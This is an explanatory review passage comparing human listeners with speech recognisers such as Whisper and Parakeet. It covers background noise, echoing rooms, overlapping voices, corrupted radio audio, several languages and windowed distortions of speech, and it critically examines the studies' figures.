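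Many people also have a mild SNR loss. In *Cortical-brainstem interplay during speech perception in older adults*, participants with normal hearing had SNR losses from −0.25 to 2.5 dB, and those with hearing loss had SNR losses from −2.5 to 8.5 dB. Some people with hearing loss did better in noise than anyone in the normal group. A recogniser with a loss of 4 dB would do worse than every normal-hearing participant but still be within the range of older people who manage everyday conversations.

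QuickSIN has three drawbacks as a test for machines. A perfect score of 30 words gives an SNR loss of −4.5 dB, so the test can't register a threshold below −2.5 dB. It counts only key words, so it doesn't penalise a recogniser for inventing text between them. The IEEE sentences have been in circulation for decades, and a model trained on large amounts of web data may well have seen some of them. The first drawback would tend to hide a machine's strengths near a perfect score, while the other two should, if anything, make a recogniser look better than it is. None of them explains why a recogniser would score as mildly impaired.

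A recogniser's threshold can be meaningfully compared with a human threshold only when people took the same test. People with normal hearing need about +2 dB on QuickSIN, while Meyer's listeners, whose hearing was equally healthy, needed about −10 dB for spoken digits. That 12 dB difference comes mostly from what the listeners had to recognise and from the noise. The type of noise alone can shift the threshold by several decibels. Karbasi, Bleeck and Kolossa (2020), in *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures*, report human thresholds of −4.8 dB in babble and −8.8 dB in white noise, a steady hiss.

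### British listeners in pub noise

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native speakers of British English with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, in base and large sizes. They used two kinds of noise at several levels. Speech-shaped noise is a steady rushing sound with the same balance of low and high frequencies as speech. Pub noise is a recording of a real pub, with voices and sudden sounds. They also had speakers record sentences with and without a cotton face mask.

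The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* found that listeners beat every system except the large Whisper model. That model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two did equally well.

Press reports disagreed about whether people or machines did better in the study. Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress* said that "humans performed best overall", while ScienceBlog's headline was *AI outperforms humans in understanding speech with one notable exception*. Listeners did beat most of the systems, but one system beat them in most conditions. "Overall" is therefore misleading if it suggests that people did better than the best machine. Someone choosing a recogniser can choose the large model, so the other systems' worse results are irrelevant to them.

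The result for speech-shaped noise is good evidence in the large Whisper model's favor because the listeners were native speakers and, according to Chodroff, the sentences appeared out of context and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it. The model presumably still benefited from the English patterns it had learned, as the listeners did, but it can't have outperformed them by guessing alone.

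The result for pub noise is harder to interpret. Babble is usually among the worst kinds of noise for people, as the thresholds of Karbasi and colleagues show, so the pub noise wasn't necessarily easy for the listeners. Something in it must have hurt Whisper more than it hurt them. The background voices are a plausible cause, because a recogniser trained to transcribe any speech has no obvious way to select the right speaker. The noise's uneven loudness could also be the cause, since people are good at catching bits of speech in the quieter moments, which steady noise lacks. Comparing two noises can't separate these explanations.

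The face masks did not change whether listeners or the model were more accurate. *Effects of face masks on speech recognition in multi-talker babble noise* (Toscano and Toscano, 2021) reports that masks mainly weaken sound above 1 kHz, which carries much of the difference between consonants such as "s" and "f". *The effects of face mask on speech production* reports that Toscano and Toscano's listeners lost at most 5.5% in accuracy in light babble but between 2.8% and 18.2% in heavy babble. The large Whisper model seems not to have the trouble with missing high frequencies that recognisers of the 1990s had, at least for the modest loss that a cotton mask causes.

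The listeners and the models also made different mistakes. When listeners could not make out a whole sentence, they tended to write down a fragment, almost always a grammatical one. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, as expected of a model that spells out sounds without a text decoder. Whisper usually produced complete, grammatical sentences, but it was more likely than the listeners to fill gaps with completely wrong information.

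Whisper's habit of guessing missing words can lower its word error rate (WER), because a wrong guess counts as one error, the same as an omitted word, while a right guess counts as none. Suppose a listener and the machine both recognize six words of a nine-word sentence. A cautious listener writes only those six and has a WER of 33%. If the machine guesses the other three and gets one right, its WER is 22%, but its transcript contains two false words that look as reliable as the rest, so a reader might well prefer the listener's incomplete version.

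### Twenty listeners and seven recognisers

De Oliveira and colleagues published the most recent comparison in English in May 2026. They mixed studio recordings with noise from public places such as cafés and bars, at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. The 20 participants typed out recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average and contained several loosely connected sentences. Each person transcribed three recordings per condition, for a total of 60 human transcripts of noisy speech. The table gives word accuracy, with negative scores counted as zero.

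| | Clean speech | Noisy speech | Points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Distil-Whisper Large v3 | 98.1% | 93.4% | 4.7 |
| Whisper Base, English only | 97.0% | 85.9% | 11.1 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

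QuartzNet is a small convolutional network from before the transformers took over. Distil-Whisper is a reduced copy of the large Whisper model.

All eight rows are within four points of each other on clean speech, but they span 37 points in noise. A buyer comparing only the clean scores would find wav2vec 2.0 and Parakeet almost equal, yet wav2vec 2.0 made six times as many errors in noise. The listeners made about three times as many errors as Parakeet and about as many as the two small Whisper models. The differences of 0.2 and 0.3 points between the listeners and those models are too small to be meaningful with 60 transcripts.

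De Oliveira and colleagues don't give margins of error for these averages. If individual transcripts vary by about 15 points around the mean, an average of 60 transcripts is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and somewhat more because each participant contributed three. The three best models' lead of 8 to 9 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but whether it shows that machines hear better than people depends on who the people were.

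### How much the listeners' backgrounds explain

De Oliveira and colleagues say the participants came "from diverse backgrounds" but give no details of their first languages, hearing or equipment. The study comes from the University of Hamburg, so many participants may have been listening to a foreign language.

Some of their errors probably came from spelling, unfamiliar words or lack of effort rather than mishearing. They got almost 5% of the words wrong even in clean studio recordings that they could pause and replay. The careful listeners of the 1990s had an error rate of about 1% on newspaper sentences with car noise in the background, though they had help with spelling.

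A simple way to correct for this is to add the 4.9 points that the listeners lost on clean speech to their score in noise. That raises their accuracy in noise to 90.5%, still below the three best models. But this assumes that the handicap stays the same in noise, and for second-language listeners it usually grows, because they are worse than native listeners at working out a half-heard word from context.

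An older result gives a better idea of how much listeners' native language might affect their errors. In the experiment with newspaper sentences that Lippmann reviewed, Dutch listeners made 2.8 times as many errors as native English speakers. If the same ratio held here, the listeners' 14.4% error rate in noise would be a weighted average of the native speakers' rate and a non-native rate 2.8 times as high.

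| Share of non-native participants | Accuracy of the native listeners in noise |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Half | 92.4% |
| All | 94.9% |

The last row gives the estimated score for native listeners if all the participants were non-native. It equals Parakeet's accuracy and slightly exceeds that of the two large Whisper models. If half the participants were non-native, the three models would still lead native listeners, but only by one to three points. These figures are rough because the ratio comes from a different experiment with other sentences, but they show that the participants' backgrounds could account for most of the models' lead and, in the extreme case, all of it.

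Where people listen could matter too. *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise* found that even the best group of listeners recruited on the web scored well below listeners in a laboratory. Participants who used laptop speakers in a shared office, for example, would have heard additional noise that the recognisers never received.

The instruction to mark incomprehensible words may also have introduced a small bias by encouraging participants to leave gaps where a recogniser would guess. Counting negative accuracies as zero worked in the other direction, because it raised the Whisper models' scores on their worst transcripts.

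The test therefore shows that the best models transcribe noisy speech better than a mixed group of ordinary people typing what they hear. That standard is useful for captions or meeting notes, where the realistic alternative to a machine is often a colleague working in a second language. The test doesn't show that Parakeet beats attentive native speakers. Patman and Chodroff's result for the large Whisper model in speech-shaped noise is better evidence for that kind of claim.

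### When software removes the noise first

Phones, headsets and video calls often run speech through enhancement software designed to remove noise before anyone hears it. De Oliveira and colleagues processed their noisy recordings with five such programs and gave the output to the same listeners and recognisers. Two of the programs, NCSN++M and SE-Mamba, are predictive and estimate the clean signal directly from the noisy one. SGMSE+ and SB-SGMSE+ are generative and build new speech step by step, guided by the noisy recording. StoRM uses a predictive step followed by a generative one.

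| Recordings | Listeners | Parakeet | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | Whisper Base | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 85.6% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 85.4% | 70.2% |
| After NCSN++M | 81.2% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| After SE-Mamba | 77.7% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| After StoRM | 76.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| After SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
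| After SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 73.4% | 77.9% | 64.4% | 68.5% |

All five speech enhancement programs made the words harder to recognise, both for the listeners and for Parakeet and the Whisper models. SGMSE+ made them hardest to recognise, yet it got the best score from a model that rates how good speech sounds. A generative program like this can replace an unclear consonant with a clear but wrong one, so the speech sounds clean but the word is different. All five programs were trained on the same data, so other enhancement software might do better.

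According to the study's text, Parakeet and Whisper outperformed the listeners in all settings. Its figures support this for Parakeet and the two large Whisper models, but not for Whisper Base or its English-only version. Whisper Base was a trivial 0.2 points below the listeners on noisy speech, 3.6 points below after SB-SGMSE+ and 4.6 points below after SGMSE+. The English-only version fell behind once, by 0.3 points after SGMSE+. Since the data are thin, even a deficit of 4 points might not hold up in a larger test. Still, the study's claim about Whisper is too broad, because Whisper Base, the smallest version tested, scored below the listeners in three of six comparisons.

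The wav2vec 2.0 column shows a different pattern. The model was 15 points behind the listeners in noise, but within two points of them after enhancement with any of the five programs. The gap closed mainly because the listeners' scores fell, except with NCSN++M, where the main reason was an 11-point rise in the model's score. After SGMSE+, wav2vec 2.0 did slightly worse than on the noisy recordings. Its weakness seems to be noise in particular, since it transcribed speech distorted by the enhancement software about as accurately as people did. Someone using such a model in a noisy place may gain from cleaning the sound first. With Parakeet or a large Whisper model, the same step lowered accuracy by 3 to 22 points in this test.

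### Heavier noise

Most of these recordings were not very noisy by human standards. Listeners got 85.6% of the words right, far above the 50% that hearing tests use as the threshold. A recogniser can be more accurate than listeners at one of these levels and less accurate at the other, even if their curves of accuracy against signal-to-noise ratio differ only slightly. Suppose a listener's accuracy levels off at 95%, because of typing errors and lapses of attention, and the recogniser's at 98%. If the recogniser's curve is also steeper and has its midpoint at −6 dB, compared with −8 dB for the listener, the recogniser will be more accurate in mild noise and less accurate in heavy noise.

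| SNR | Listener | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dB | 94% | 98% |
| 0 dB | 91% | 95% |
| −5 dB | 73% | 63% |
| −10 dB | 29% | 8% |

A study at 0 dB and above would declare the machine the winner by four points. An audiologist who measured thresholds would find that the same machine needed speech almost 2 dB stronger than the listener did. (These numbers are invented, with slopes of k = 0.4 and 0.6 in the logistic formula.)

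In *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024), Whisper matched or exceeded listeners' accuracy, but only at the more favourable SNRs, according to a later summary in Aldholmi's *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (2026). *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) measured thresholds on unpredictable American English sentences and rated the largest Whisper model as mildly hearing impaired. In both this test and QuickSIN, which is also based on thresholds, machines did no better than people.

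Aldholmi's own experiment covers a wider range of noise, from +10 down to −10 dB, though in Arabic, on which recognisers have had less training. He mixed 40 sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft and played them to 20 students with normal sight and hearing, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss, who took off their hearing aids. Participants could replay each sentence as often as they liked before repeating it aloud, so they could not make spelling mistakes. The two recognisers were Whisper and TurboScribe, a commercial transcription service.

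| SNR | Sighted | Blind | Hearing loss | Whisper | TurboScribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 dB | 95% | 98% | 80% | 94% | 92% |
| +5 dB | 88% | 95% | 65% | 85% | 82% |
| −5 dB | 75% | 90% | 45% | 70% | 65% |
| −10 dB | 60% | 85% | 25% | 55% | 50% |

By these figures, Whisper trailed the sighted students at every level, by one point in the lightest noise and five in the heaviest. It needed speech about 2 to 3 dB stronger to match their scores at −10 and −5 dB. Aldholmi found no significant difference between the students and either machine, but with 20 students and 40 sentences, he could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

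The study also contradicts itself. Aldholmi gives separate error rates for commands and questions, and there were 20 of each, so the average of the two rates should match the overall rate. At −10 dB, the students' rates of 32% and 18% average 25%, but the table implies 40%. Whisper's rates of 25% and 20% average 22.5%, but the table implies 45%. Whisper is therefore slightly ahead of the students by the separate rates but behind them by the table. At most, the comparison suggests that Whisper and the students did equally well.

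The blind listeners did much better than the students and the machines in heavy noise, whether their accuracy was 85%, as in the table, or a little over 90%, as in the separate figures. All ten were men and nearly all had been blind from birth, so they are a small and unusual group. Even so, a recogniser can match one group of people with normal hearing and still be far behind another.

### The results side by side

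The table leaves out speech processed by enhancement software. "Level" means a study found no clear difference. None of these studies tested the commercial systems at the top of the 2026 rankings, which may do better in noise than anything listed here.

| Study | Noise | Listeners | Model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaney and Fitzgerald | Four-talker babble, 25 to 0 dB | People with normal hearing | Several modern recognisers | Level with the best, listeners ahead of the rest |
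| Patman and Chodroff | Speech-shaped noise | Native British speakers | Whisper large | Whisper |
| Patman and Chodroff | Pub noise | Native British speakers | Whisper large | Level |
| Patman and Chodroff | Both | Native British speakers | wav2vec 2.0, Whisper base | Listeners |
| *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* | Speech-shaped noise, speakers with a foreign accent | Human transcribers | Whisper | Level or Whisper |
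| Hoffner and colleagues | Noise, unpredictable sentences | Human listeners | Largest Whisper | Listeners, by a small margin |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | Public places, −2.5 to 10 dB | 20 people of diverse backgrounds | Parakeet, Whisper Large v3 Turbo, Distil-Whisper | Recognisers |
| de Oliveira and colleagues | Public places, −2.5 to 10 dB | 20 people of diverse backgrounds | Whisper Base | Level |
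| de Oliveira and colleagues | Public places, −2.5 to 10 dB | 20 people of diverse backgrounds | wav2vec 2.0 | Listeners |
| Aldholmi | Aircraft boarding, +10 to −10 dB, Arabic | 20 sighted students | Whisper, TurboScribe | Level |
| Aldholmi | Aircraft boarding, +10 to −10 dB, Arabic | 10 blind people | Whisper, TurboScribe | Listeners |

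## How do they compare in echoing rooms, competing speech, damaged audio and other languages?

Most comparisons of people and machines in added noise give both the same intact recording, usually in English. Outside these tests, rooms add echoes, other people talk at the same time, radio links can damage the signal, and most people in the world speak a language other than English.

There is less evidence on these conditions, and much of it covers only Whisper. Listeners did clearly better than recognisers in echoing rooms and on a faulty radio link. In Arabic and Dutch, recognisers did about as well as ordinary listeners. On one very poor recording, Whisper did as well as some of the better human transcribers.

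### What a second ear adds

A noise on a listener's right reaches the right ear first. If it comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, the delay at the left ear is roughly

Δt = (r / c)(θ + sin θ)

where r is the radius of the head (about 8.75 cm), c is the speed of sound (343 metres per second) and θ is in radians. For a noise directly to one side, the delay is 0.66 milliseconds. The head also blocks some of the sound, so the noise is weaker at the far ear. As Schütze and colleagues (2023) explain, listeners use these differences in time and level to attend to the speech and suppress the noise. Hearing researchers call the improvement spatial release from masking, and Vicente and colleagues (2025) describe it as a significant benefit when speech and noise come from different places.

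A simplified example shows why the second ear matters. Suppose the talker is straight ahead, so the speech s reaches both ears together, while the noise n reaches the left ear Δt later:

right(t) = s(t) + n(t)

left(t) = s(t) + n(t − Δt)

Delaying the right-ear signal by Δt and subtracting it from the left gives

left(t) − right(t − Δt) = s(t) − s(t − Δt)

With two ears, lining up the noise in both signals and subtracting one from the other removes the noise. This leaves the speech minus a slightly delayed copy of itself, which weakens some frequencies but keeps much of the speech intact. The brain can't do this so precisely, and real noise differs between the ears in level as well as in timing. A single microphone records only the sum of speech and noise, s(t) + n(t), so the recogniser can't subtract the noise this way and has to separate the two by what speech usually sounds like.

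Speech2Text, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper all take a single channel of audio. Software normally merges the two channels of a stereo recording before passing it to the recogniser, which discards the differences between them. A device with several microphones can pick out sound from one direction before this step, so not every product that uses a single-channel recogniser has this limitation. People also lose the benefit of differences between what each ear hears in any test that plays one mixed recording to both ears.

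### Echoing rooms

A room adds delayed, weaker copies of a voice to the voice itself. Researchers simulate this with the room's impulse response h, which is what a microphone in the room records after a single sharp click. If x is the dry speech, the speech in the room is

y[n] = Σ h[k] · x[n − k], summed over every delay k

Echoes fill the short silences between speech sounds and blur one syllable into the next. Noise also bounces off the walls and arrives from many directions, so no single delay cancels it. Distance makes the problem worse because the direct sound drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes stay about equally strong. When someone moves from half a metre to four metres away from a smart speaker, their direct speech therefore becomes 18 dB weaker relative to the echoes.

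Hoffner and colleagues compared Whisper with human listeners in German, using speech material from hearing tests. The comparison covered different rooms, with echoes and with noise from one direction. In the echoing rooms, the gap between Whisper and the listeners reached at least 5.9 dB. The team included Meyer, who had measured the gap between machines and listeners for spoken digits in 2013.

Hearing tests of this type often use a matrix test. Its sentences are five words long and unpredictable in meaning, such as "Nina gives seven old chairs" (Kliesch and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy rises by roughly 13 percentage points per decibel near the threshold. With that slope, a gap of 5.9 dB means that listeners would get about 96% of the words at the noise level where Whisper gets half.

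This gap has causes besides echo. Hoffner and colleagues found that Whisper's threshold was 4.9 dB worse for German speech than for English. If the difference is the same in an echoing room, a 5.9 dB gap would shrink to about 1 dB in English. The listeners presumably also used both ears, so a device with several microphones might close part of the gap without any change to the recogniser.

Echoes without added noise do little harm to a large model. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026) tests Whisper on 1,600 clean recordings and on echoing versions of them. The echoes added 15.5 percentage points to the WER of Whisper's tiny version, 7.4 to the small one, 5.9 to the medium one and only 2.3 to Large v3. The study did not test human listeners. The error rates on clean recordings are suspiciously high, at 29% even for Large v3, which averages about 7% on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The recordings or their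 reference transcripts may be unusual, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact increases in WER.

These small penalties are consistent with the 5.9 dB gap. A large model may transcribe a slightly echoing voice well in a quiet room but still miss far more words than a human listener when there is also noise. Newer recognisers are more accurate than Whisper overall, but no known study has repeated Hoffner and colleagues' room test with one of them.

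### German, Arabic, Dutch and smaller languages

The German penalty also helps to explain two claims by Hoffner and colleagues that seem to contradict each other. They rate the largest Whisper model as mildly hearing impaired in American English when speech and noise come from the same place, but they also estimate that it can beat people with normal hearing in American English when there is no echo. The rating describes how the model did in English, whereas the estimate relies on the difference between the languages, apparently by subtracting the penalty from German results.

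Suppose, with invented numbers, that German listeners have a threshold of −7 dB and Whisper has one of −4 dB. Subtracting 4.9 dB gives Whisper a threshold of −8.9 dB in English, which is better than the German listeners' −7 dB. But if American listeners reach −10 dB on the English test, Whisper is still 1.1 dB behind them. The two claims can therefore both be true only if they refer to different conditions or compare Whisper with different listener thresholds. The direct result is safer to rely on, and it puts Whisper slightly behind people in English too.

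Aldholmi expected machines to do worse than humans by a wider margin in Arabic than in English, because recognisers have been trained on less Arabic, but Whisper roughly matched his sighted students. He suspects that the short, carefully spoken sentences made the task too easy in light noise, and he doubts that the result would hold for spontaneous speech or dialects.

The scores of the other two groups of listeners in his study were much further from Whisper's. Blind listeners did as well at −10 dB as Whisper did at +5 dB. By interpolation, people with hearing loss needed about 0 dB to get 55% of the words, a score Whisper reached at −10 dB. From the lightest noise to the heaviest, Whisper lost 39 points, the sighted students 35 and the people with hearing loss 55. These figures don't support Aldholmi's claim that the machines' decline in noise resembles that of the people with hearing loss.

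Aldholmi also split the errors by type, averaged over all noise levels.

| | Deletions | Substitutions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Sighted students | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| TurboScribe | 8% | 16% | 17% |

The three rates in each row don't add up to the average WER, as they should. Whisper's add up to 44%, but its WER averages 24% over the four noise levels. The students' add up to 37%, but their WER averages about 20%. The rates are unreliable as absolute numbers, though their proportions may still be informative. About half of the students' errors were missing words, compared with a sixth of Whisper's.

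All three groups of listeners did better on questions than on commands, while the machines showed no significant difference. Aldholmi attributes the listeners' advantage to the rising pitch of Arabic questions, which people can use when noise hides the consonants. However, the questions and commands were different sentences, so their wording could explain some of the advantage. He doesn't say which version of Whisper he tested, so it is hard to know whether a newer one has replaced it. The study is also recent, so others have had little time to repeat it.

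Results for Dutch are more favourable to machines. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared current recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children and older adults and on Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium, all of which recognisers often handle badly. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, and Google's telephone model did best. Huisman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. Their results are compatible with the German penalty, because they tested unusual speakers and the German penalty concerns heavy noise.

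Accuracy in a given language depends heavily on the recogniser. *BuzzASR* (2026) compares Whisper with newer multilingual models. The table gives error scores for a few languages, and lower is better. Meta built Omnilingual 7B to handle a very large number of languages. Cohere, which built another of the models, leads the English leaderboard.

| Language | Whisper | Omnilingual 7B | Cohere | Qwen3 |
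|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 2.3 | 3.2 | 82.0 | 6.7 |
| Macedonian | 5.8 | 3.5 | 98.1 | 17.1 |
| Mandarin | 15.3 | 26.8 | 40.4 | 52.3 |
| Marathi | 20.3 | 6.2 | 106.3 | 29.3 |
| Maltese | 26.4 | 4.7 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Malayalam | 87.9 | 9.4 | 105.0 | 101.3 |

In Malayalam, a language of southern India, Whisper is almost useless, while the newer Meta model makes about a tenth as many errors. Cohere's scores near and above 100 suggest that its model never learned most of these languages. The table has no human scores, so it can't give a human-machine gap. It does show that a gap measured with Whisper in one language is a poor guide to the gap in another language or with another model. The German penalty of 4.9 dB might be much smaller, or larger, in a recogniser with different training data.

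### Several people talking at once

A listener can follow one voice among several and ignore the others. This is difficult for an ordinary recogniser even when every word is loud enough, because users cannot tell it which voice to transcribe. They can at least give an instruction such as "write down what the woman says" to an audio language model, which takes sound as input and can answer questions about it.

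In *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) tested whether such a model would do better. Their recordings, partly modelled on the listening puzzles websites use to block bots, included overlapping voices, speech hidden in noise, stretched or spliced words and simulated phone lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model solved 9 of 131 recordings, or 6.9%. Whisper's base version and OpenAI's hosted Whisper service each solved 6, the small version 2 and the tiny version 1. Nine volunteers averaged 52% on 23 recordings, with individual scores from 30% to 83%.

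Noever and McKee tested seven models on 131 recordings each, and the 917 "challenges" they report are the total number of attempts. Two models solved nothing. They may have failed to run, since the summary of results lists 262 attempts with errors, exactly twice 131. For overlapping speech, the models together got 17.9% right, which fits 5 correct answers in 28 attempts. That would mean each model tried only four such recordings, too few to establish how well any of them follows one voice among several.

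The human volunteers tried far fewer recordings than the models, so the comparison is fair only if the 23 they tried were typical. Noever and McKee also describe human performance on the benchmark as "near-perfect", which doesn't fit an average of 52%. Scoring a whole recording as right or wrong exaggerates weakness. One puzzle was a string of seven digits, and a recogniser that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently, would get all seven right only 0.8⁷ = 21% of the time.

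Noever and McKee found that accuracy on overlapping speech improved significantly when a program separated the voices before transcription. Telling the recogniser that two speakers were present barely helped. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in separating the voices rather than recognising the words.

A repeat of the test would need more listeners and newer models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and developers have since released newer systems for live speech. Apart from the hosted service, the test used only the three smallest versions of Whisper, so readers can infer little from it about the best recognisers of 2025, let alone those of 2026.

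### Licence plates over a bad radio link

Police and firefighters often exchange short messages containing a number or name that a listener can't guess from the rest of the sentence. A digital radio compresses the voice into a small number of bits. If some bits change during transmission, the receiver briefly produces the wrong sound, which is a different kind of damage from background noise.

*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (Janak, Dozier and colleagues, 2025) compared people and speech recognisers on damaged recordings of made-up New Jersey licence plates. A synthetic female voice read each plate in the NATO alphabet, so K47BRT became "kilo four seven bravo romeo tango". Software compressed the recordings with one of two codecs, P.25 Phase 2 for emergency radio or AMR wideband for mobile phones, and then corrupted bits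 in bursts of up to ten. Twenty-nine workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk each heard 60 plates, once each, and typed what they heard. Google's speech-to-text service and the medium and large Whisper models transcribed the same recordings.

People beat Google in every condition, and they beat both Whisper models at all but the smallest burst size. At that size, Whisper Large matched people on AMR, and both Whisper models were slightly but not significantly better than people on P.25. The gap between people and machines grew as the bursts got longer.

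Janak and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that Whisper did better than people on short bursts of errors. The difference was not significant. The caption to their results also gives an error probability of zero for the smallest burst size, although their description of the method implies that the probability was the same for every burst size. If the caption is right, Whisper matched people only when the link introduced no errors.

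Another program had to turn each transcript into a plate, and it may have cost the recognisers some points. It discarded common English words and matched everything else to the most similar word in the NATO alphabet. Suppose Whisper writes "kilo for seven bravo romeo mango". The program correctly changes "mango" to "tango", but it throws away "for" as a common word, and the answer becomes K7BRT. The score for a plate is

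score = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

One of the six characters is missing, so the score is 1 − 1/6 = 83%, even though "for" sounds the same as "four". This flaw can't explain most of the result, because Whisper matched people at the smallest burst size when scored by the same program.

The listeners heard each plate only once, used their own equipment and had no particular training in radio work, so an experienced dispatcher might do better. Google's recogniser might also have done better with hints about expected words, since the vocabulary was so small, but Janak and colleagues didn't use that option. Both recognisers date from about 2023, and newer versions and rivals have followed. The recordings and the listeners' answers are public, so it would be fairly easy to rerun the machine half of the experiment with a current system.

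### Recordings that people can hardly make out

Secret recordings in criminal cases combine most of these problems, with distant microphones, background noise and several people talking over each other. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, used a 44-second recording of a band rehearsal as a legal stand-in for one. Four Australians talk across a room while someone plays music, and an iPhone streams it all to Facebook. She compared this recording with an eight-second clip of an Irish woman introducing herself clearly into a phone.

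This updated her own 2022 experiment, in which the transcription program Descript got about 96% of the clear recording right and 1.7% of the rehearsal. In the newer test of eight systems, some made no errors on the clear clip, and Whisper did best on the rehearsal, with 50% right. That is a large gain in about two years, but the comparison is between different systems and rests on about 115 words.

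People also found the rehearsal hard to transcribe. In a separate experiment that Loakes describes, 40 human transcribers worked on a section of the same recording. The top 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right, which implies that the other 29 got less than half. Whisper would then have ranked roughly eleventh out of 41. The comparison is loose because the people heard only a section, but it doesn't show a large human advantage. Loakes still concludes that such audio is unsuitable for automatic transcription, and a transcript with half the words wrong or missing would be poor evidence whether a person or a machine produced it. Loakes wrote the reference transcript with help from the video and one of the people in the recording.

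Whisper's result also changed when Loakes tried it again two months later. It transcribed more of the rehearsal but got more of it wrong. Other systems gave different results for the same recording depending on whether the file was a WAV or an MP3. Accuracy also varies between speakers. In an experiment by other researchers that Loakes reviews, Amazon's recogniser had error rates from 11.2% to 33% on clear recordings of 99 people with the same accent. A single recording of four people can show that a recogniser may fail badly, but it can't show how often that happens.

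Some of these failures start before any sound reaches the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tests newer dictation systems, including ones from Google, ElevenLabs and Zoom, on whispered speech. On normal speech, all had error rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. On whispered speech, four left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the rest left out at most 3%. OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 2.1% on whispered speech in one set-up and 42.9% in another. In the second, a speech-detection program first removed whatever it classified as silence. With the Qwen recogniser, making the same kind of detector less strict cut the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%.

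## Do machines fail in the same way as listeners?

A listener and a recogniser that each get 80% of the words right have the same WER, whether they miss the same words or entirely different ones. If they miss the same words, they probably depend on the same parts of the sound, and a recording that is hard for one will be hard for the other. If they miss different words, their equal scores may be a coincidence of that one test.

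A statistic called Cohen's kappa separates the two cases. Suppose each gets 80 out of 100 words right. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, both would be right on 64% of the words and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. With a for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If they miss the same 20 words, a is 100% and kappa is 1. If they share no missed words, a is 60% and kappa is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. De Oliveira and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 between listeners and Whisper Base is a coarser measure of agreement. Both tended to do badly on the same recordings, but they could still have missed different words in them.

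To look for such differences, some researchers distort speech step by step and compare how accuracy changes for people and machines, while others examine the wrong answers.

### Speech cut into short windows

*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) tested four recognisers on distortions that hearing researchers have tried on people since the 1950s. Two were transformers (Speech2Text and wav2vec 2.0), one was a recurrent network (DeepSpeech), and one was a convolutional network (Silero). All four were trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested on LibriSpeech recordings not used in training.

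Most of the distortions cut the recording into windows of equal length, change each window, and rejoin the windows in their original order. Reversal, for example, moves the sample at position n in a window of W samples to position W − 1 − n. With 50-millisecond windows, the two-second command "turn the kitchen lights off now" becomes 40 snippets of 800 samples, each playing backwards. Adolfi and colleagues tried 58 window lengths for reversal, from an eighth of a millisecond to 1.2 seconds.

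| Distortion | Listeners | The four recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing each window | Perfect from 5 to 50 ms, partly intelligible beyond 100 ms | Closely follow the human curve |
| Shuffling the samples in each window | Steeper decline than with reversal | Same pattern, with speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Speeding up or slowing down | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, with more trouble when speech is fast | Same pattern |
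| Averaging the sound over blocks of time and frequency, like a pixelated picture | Easier than reversal at the same window length | Same pattern |
| Covering half of each window with noise or silence | Accuracy falls, recovers and falls again as the windows shrink | Differ from each other, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
| Compressing speech and inserting silences | Recover when the silences restore the original duration | All get steadily worse |

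Reversing short windows does little damage, probably because playing a window backwards changes the order of the sound inside it but not how much energy it has at each frequency. Speech2Text's log-mel features record the energy in each band over 25 milliseconds but not the order of the sound within that time, so reversing very short windows should change its input only a little. Once the windows are longer than 100 milliseconds, reversal starts to swap whole speech sounds. Shuffling is more destructive because it also scrambles the frequencies, so a window of only 2 milliseconds, or 32 samples, is enough to ruin the speech.

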